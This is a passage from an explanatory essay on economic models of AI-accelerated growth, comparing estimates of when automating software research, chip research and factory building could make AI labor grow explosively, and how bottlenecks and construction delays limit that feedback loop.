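The first is the share of production work that AI does, f_Y. The second comes from research on technology in general. AI's share of that research is f_G, the return to it is r_G, and α is the share of output that goes to equipment. The table uses returns of 1 for software and 5 for hardware, and an illustrative value of one third for both r_G and α.

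| Work that AI does | Software | Hardware | Economic loop | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software research | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20% of hardware research | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 13% of all tasks | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 1.33 |

These values reproduce the thresholds that Davidson and colleagues report. Automating 20 percent of hardware research is enough by itself, and so is automating 13 percent of tasks everywhere, apart from a small rounding difference. Fully automating software research alone is right at the threshold. In their simulation of the last combination, growth reaches a singularity, the point at which the model's values become infinite, within six years.

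Hardware research means improving chips, as engineers do at NVIDIA or ASML. Work in fabs and on building sites is production, so it enters the sum only through E and counts for much less. In the simplified version, automating 20 percent of hardware research adds 1 to the sum, while automating 20 percent of all production work adds 0.2. Automating all production work and no research, as in Binder's economy, gives exactly 1, which means fast growth at a constant rate.

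The 20 percent threshold depends on the high return to hardware research. Forethought also estimates that computing per dollar has historically doubled about five times for each doubling of research inputs. But those inputs included laboratories and equipment as well as people, and Forethought expects a lower return when only the thinking increases. If the return were 2.5, AI would have to do 40 percent of hardware research, or 20 percent of all tasks. For software, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so full software automation could fall on either side of the threshold.

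### The race between bottlenecks and automation

When σ is 1, AI's share of research costs stays the same however much AI labor there is. When σ is below 1, adding AI labor makes the automated tasks so cheap that their share of costs shrinks. The condition for an explosion depends on this cost share rather than on the number of tasks automated. Suppose AI accounts for 20 percent of hardware research costs, σ is 0.5 and AI labor increases tenfold. AI's cost share falls from 20 to 2.4 percent, and the hardware term in the sum falls from 1 to 0.12. Growth that was at the threshold of an explosion would then slow down.

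AI can keep its share by taking over more tasks. If all tasks are equally important, the ratio of automated tasks to human tasks has to rise in proportion to

(AI labor ÷ human labor)^(1−σ).

The table shows what share of tasks AI must do to keep its cost share at 20 percent, starting from 20 percent of tasks.

| Increase in AI labor | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 56% | 44% | 33% |
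| 100-fold | 86% | 71% | 50% |
| 1,000-fold | 97% | 89% | 67% |

Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. At the baseline growth of 7.5-fold a year and a σ of 0.5, the share of tasks automated would have to rise from 20 to 41 percent in one year and to 84 percent in three. If growth accelerated, automation would have to reach those levels sooner.

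Automating 41 percent of chip research looks plausible, since agents already write hardware code and lay out small circuits. To reach 84 percent, AI would probably also have to do much of the verification and the physical experiments behind new manufacturing processes. The experiments with chip design and etching give little reason to expect that within three years. But the explosion doesn't have to come from hardware research alone, and a larger contribution from software would lower the share of hardware research that AI has to automate.

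### Tasks that people still do

Jones and Tonetti expect a much slower acceleration. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3, lower than many estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor. As evidence for a low value, they note that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

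Jones and Tonetti first ask what would happen if machines did some tasks without limit while everything else stayed the same. The earlier formula for the ceiling on output applies here, with the cost share of all the other tasks in place of labor's share. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Unlimited machine labor in half of all paid work, which is a third of the economy, would raise output by just under 19 percent (their figure is 18). If σ were 0.75, it would more than triple output. With σ back at its earlier value, output would rise 3.6-fold if machines did 95 percent of the economy's tasks, measured by cost, without limit and no more people moved to the remaining tasks.

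In the full model, automation raises growth, which funds research that automates still more. In one simulation, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as in the American private business sector since 1950. Average income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than with constant growth. In the other, the gap is 9.5 points throughout the economy, as it has been in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential task.

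Even the fast simulation takes decades, although its feedback is well above the threshold. Jones and Tonetti measure the feedback's strength with a number Φ, where growth can explode by itself above 1, and the fast simulation has a Φ of 2.06. A rough formula for the time until the explosion is

years = 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate).

At their initial growth rate of 4.2 percent, the formula gives 23 years. Including the time until the last human tasks disappear raises this to 40 years. But for a quantity that already grows 2.5-fold a year, a continuous rate of 92 percent, the formula gives about one year. The difference in starting growth rates probably explains much of the gap between the two forecasts, since Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation to AI progress and Jones and Tonetti calibrate theirs to whole industries. The formula would apply to AI computing only if AI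 itself generated the growth, but much of today's growth comes from rising investment.

The models also differ in how automation spreads. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single process automates research and ordinary production together, so software research can't get far ahead of construction. In Davidson and colleagues' model, each field is automated separately, which is more realistic because AI already does far more for programmers than for pipe fitters. But average income depends heavily on work like pipe fitting, so Jones and Tonetti's slower forecast is a better guide to the economy than to AI capabilities.

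Jones and Tonetti's numbers are also fragile. They asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the smallest gap between machines and people that fits the private business data falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

### When more intelligence stops helping

A Brookings working paper makes a related argument about physical work. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people could do remotely, and a physical sector, whose work needs someone or something on site. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical. If P is physical output and I is intelligence output, total output is

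Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Output has a ceiling however much I grows, because σ between the two sectors is 0.6, which is below 1. With the weight τ at 0.2, the ceiling is τ^(1/ρ) × P, or about 11 times P, so raising it requires more P.

With Kording and Marinescu's starting values, adding AI can raise output at most 3.2-fold. This assumes that AI already does all the intelligence work, all people work in the physical sector, and the stock of physical equipment stays fixed. The first doubling of AI raises output by 37 percent, and ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, raise it 3.1-fold. If σ were above 1, as in one of their simulations, output would keep growing as AI was added.

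The levelling off results largely from holding physical inputs fixed. In the same formula, doubling the physical sector's output doubles the limit, so robots that built more robots and factories would keep raising it. The result therefore fits a few years in which AI improves much faster than anyone can build, but not an economy that has automated construction. The value of σ is also uncertain. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that no one has measured it directly, so they use the middle of Oberfield and Raval's range for capital and labor in factories.

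In another respect, the model overstates how easily AI can grow. It assumes that AI capital doubles every 6 or 24 months without using any physical output, but real AI capital consists largely of chips, power plants and buildings. A shortage of fabs or electricians would limit the intelligence sector too, and growth could slow well before intelligence stopped being useful.

### The strength of the software loop today

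None of these models shows how strong the feedback is now. Cunningham and colleagues attempt a rough estimate for software alone, leaving out growth in computing power. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. One point on that scale is about the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

Tripling the efficiency of AI software adds about 7 points to the index. Judging by recent history, tripling efficiency again the next year requires tripling research effort. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if the extra 7 points of capability can triple research effort without more people or chips, which requires each point to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

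The actual gain is about 9 percent per point, by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. Studies in early 2025 did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, but by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported getting four times as much done with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues spread that fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 9 percent per point, a year's progress in software raises research effort 1.9-fold instead of threefold. The gain over the 16 points would have to be nearly twelvefold to meet the condition.

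The 9 percent figure is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and engineers' work is only part of research. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be 4 percent per point.

But the figure is an average over a period in which AI's usefulness rose quickly, so the value at the end of that period may be much higher than 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. They also cite a comparison of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models from 2025.

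The threshold is also uncertain because it assumes that software efficiency triples each year, and Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, tenfold. At tenfold, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which the 9 percent estimate would already exceed. If research effort has recently grown faster than threefold, as the OpenAI figure suggests, the threshold rises again. The calculation is good evidence that the loop is no longer negligible, but only weak evidence about whether it has passed the threshold.

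Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be limited to tasks a computer can check. AI could become much better at making code run faster, for example, without becoming equally good at running a construction project. The acceleration could also be brief. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can only double the program's speed, and further progress then depends on improvements that AI may be worse at finding.

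### Three routes to faster growth

AI could increase the supply of AI labor by improving software on existing chips, designing better chips or building more factories. The earlier illustration of 2.5-fold growth in computing combined a doubling of computing power per wafer with a 25 percent rise in lithography machines. Adding the tripling of software efficiency gives the baseline:

3 × 2 × 1.25 = 7.5.

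The table shows how this baseline changes if one route makes two years of progress in one year and the others stay the same. It also gives Forethought's estimates of the chance that each route would keep accelerating without help from the others once AI did all the work in that route. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict.

| | Software on existing chips | Better chips | More factories |
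|---|---|---|---|
| Labor that AI has to replace | Researchers and engineers at AI companies | Chip designers, process engineers, equipment researchers | Technicians, electricians, pipe fitters, machinists, optics specialists |
| Delay | About 3 months | Many months | Years |
| Yearly growth in AI labor at double speed | 22.5-fold | 15-fold | 9.4-fold |
| Chance of accelerating alone | 50% | 65% | 80% |
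| What runs short if σ is low | Computing for experiments | Test wafers, verification | Any scarce trade or machine |

Improving software requires none of the manual workers in the table, so σ between technicians and machines hardly affects early software progress. The important σ is between research labor and computing power, for which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates were 2.58 and roughly zero. If the true value is near zero, software could not improve much faster than the supply of chips allowed.

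Software may depend on chips in another way. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic advances pay off mainly in large training runs. In an extreme example, they write capability as

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until someone builds more chips. But they also suggest that companies may have found such algorithms because they expected to have more computing each year. If the chips stopped coming, researchers might look for other kinds of improvement.

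Research into better chips has a high return and doesn't require more fabs, but an improvement helps only once a fab has made the new chips. This matters less when sales are growing quickly. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, about 60 percent of all AI chips ever sold are less than a year old, so a new design soon accounts for most of the world's AI computing. If sales were flat and chips lasted five years, only 20 percent of the chips in use would be that new. Progress through better chips would therefore be much slower if factories stopped expanding. If σ is low, it would also be slowed by engineers who still have to approve designs or run test wafers.

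More factories would add the least at first. If lithography machines and everything else in chipmaking doubled every year, as in Binder's fully automated economy, the 1.25 in the baseline would become 2, and computing power would grow fourfold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Without better chips, computing power would grow more slowly than AI computing does now, even in an economy that doubled every year, which would be unprecedented. Factory growth will matter more once AI can no longer increase its share of the world's chips and investment.

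This route is the most exposed to a low σ because it needs so many different kinds of work. In the simplified version, if σ is 1, builders can make up for a shortage of electricians by using more of something else. With σ between 0.3 and 0.7 and a fixed workforce, output can't rise above the ceilings calculated from the statistical estimates. Local opposition can also stop projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data center projects canceled in the first three months of 2026 after local pushback.

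### Delays and the shape of the curve

A long delay in the feedback loop postpones growth and can also prevent a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't reach a singularity unless the time each round of the loop takes shrinks rapidly toward zero. With a fixed delay, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period, and a limited number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Standard models, including the one by Davidson and colleagues, obscure this limit because they treat progress as continuous.

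If a round takes three months in the software loop and two years in the factory loop, five years allow 20 software rounds but only two and a half factory rounds. If every round doubled AI labor, the software loop would multiply it by about a million and the factory loop by less than six. The factory loop could reach a singularity only if construction kept getting faster. If the first round took 24 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into 48 months. But concrete needs time to harden, and wafers take months to process. If a round can't take less than six months, the rounds would last 24, 12, 6, 6, 6 months and so on. Growth could still be very fast, but at one doubling per round it would settle at two doublings a year.

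Ord also finds that growth can speed up forever without reaching a singularity. The six-year forecast by Davidson and colleagues is therefore better evidence that growth could become very fast than that it would reach a singularity. Software research would have to supply most of the early acceleration, since six years leave time for only three two-year rounds of construction.

Forethought considers it plausible that a burst of software progress would come first and then run out. In one of its scenarios, AI software improves about a thousandfold before progress slows, and later gains come more slowly from chip technology and factories. In another, software and chip design are not enough to accelerate progress, so AI starts out improving at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up as robots take over chip production. A σ well below 1 makes either scenario more likely than a single uninterrupted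 explosion. In both, later growth depends on how soon machines can build and run fabs.
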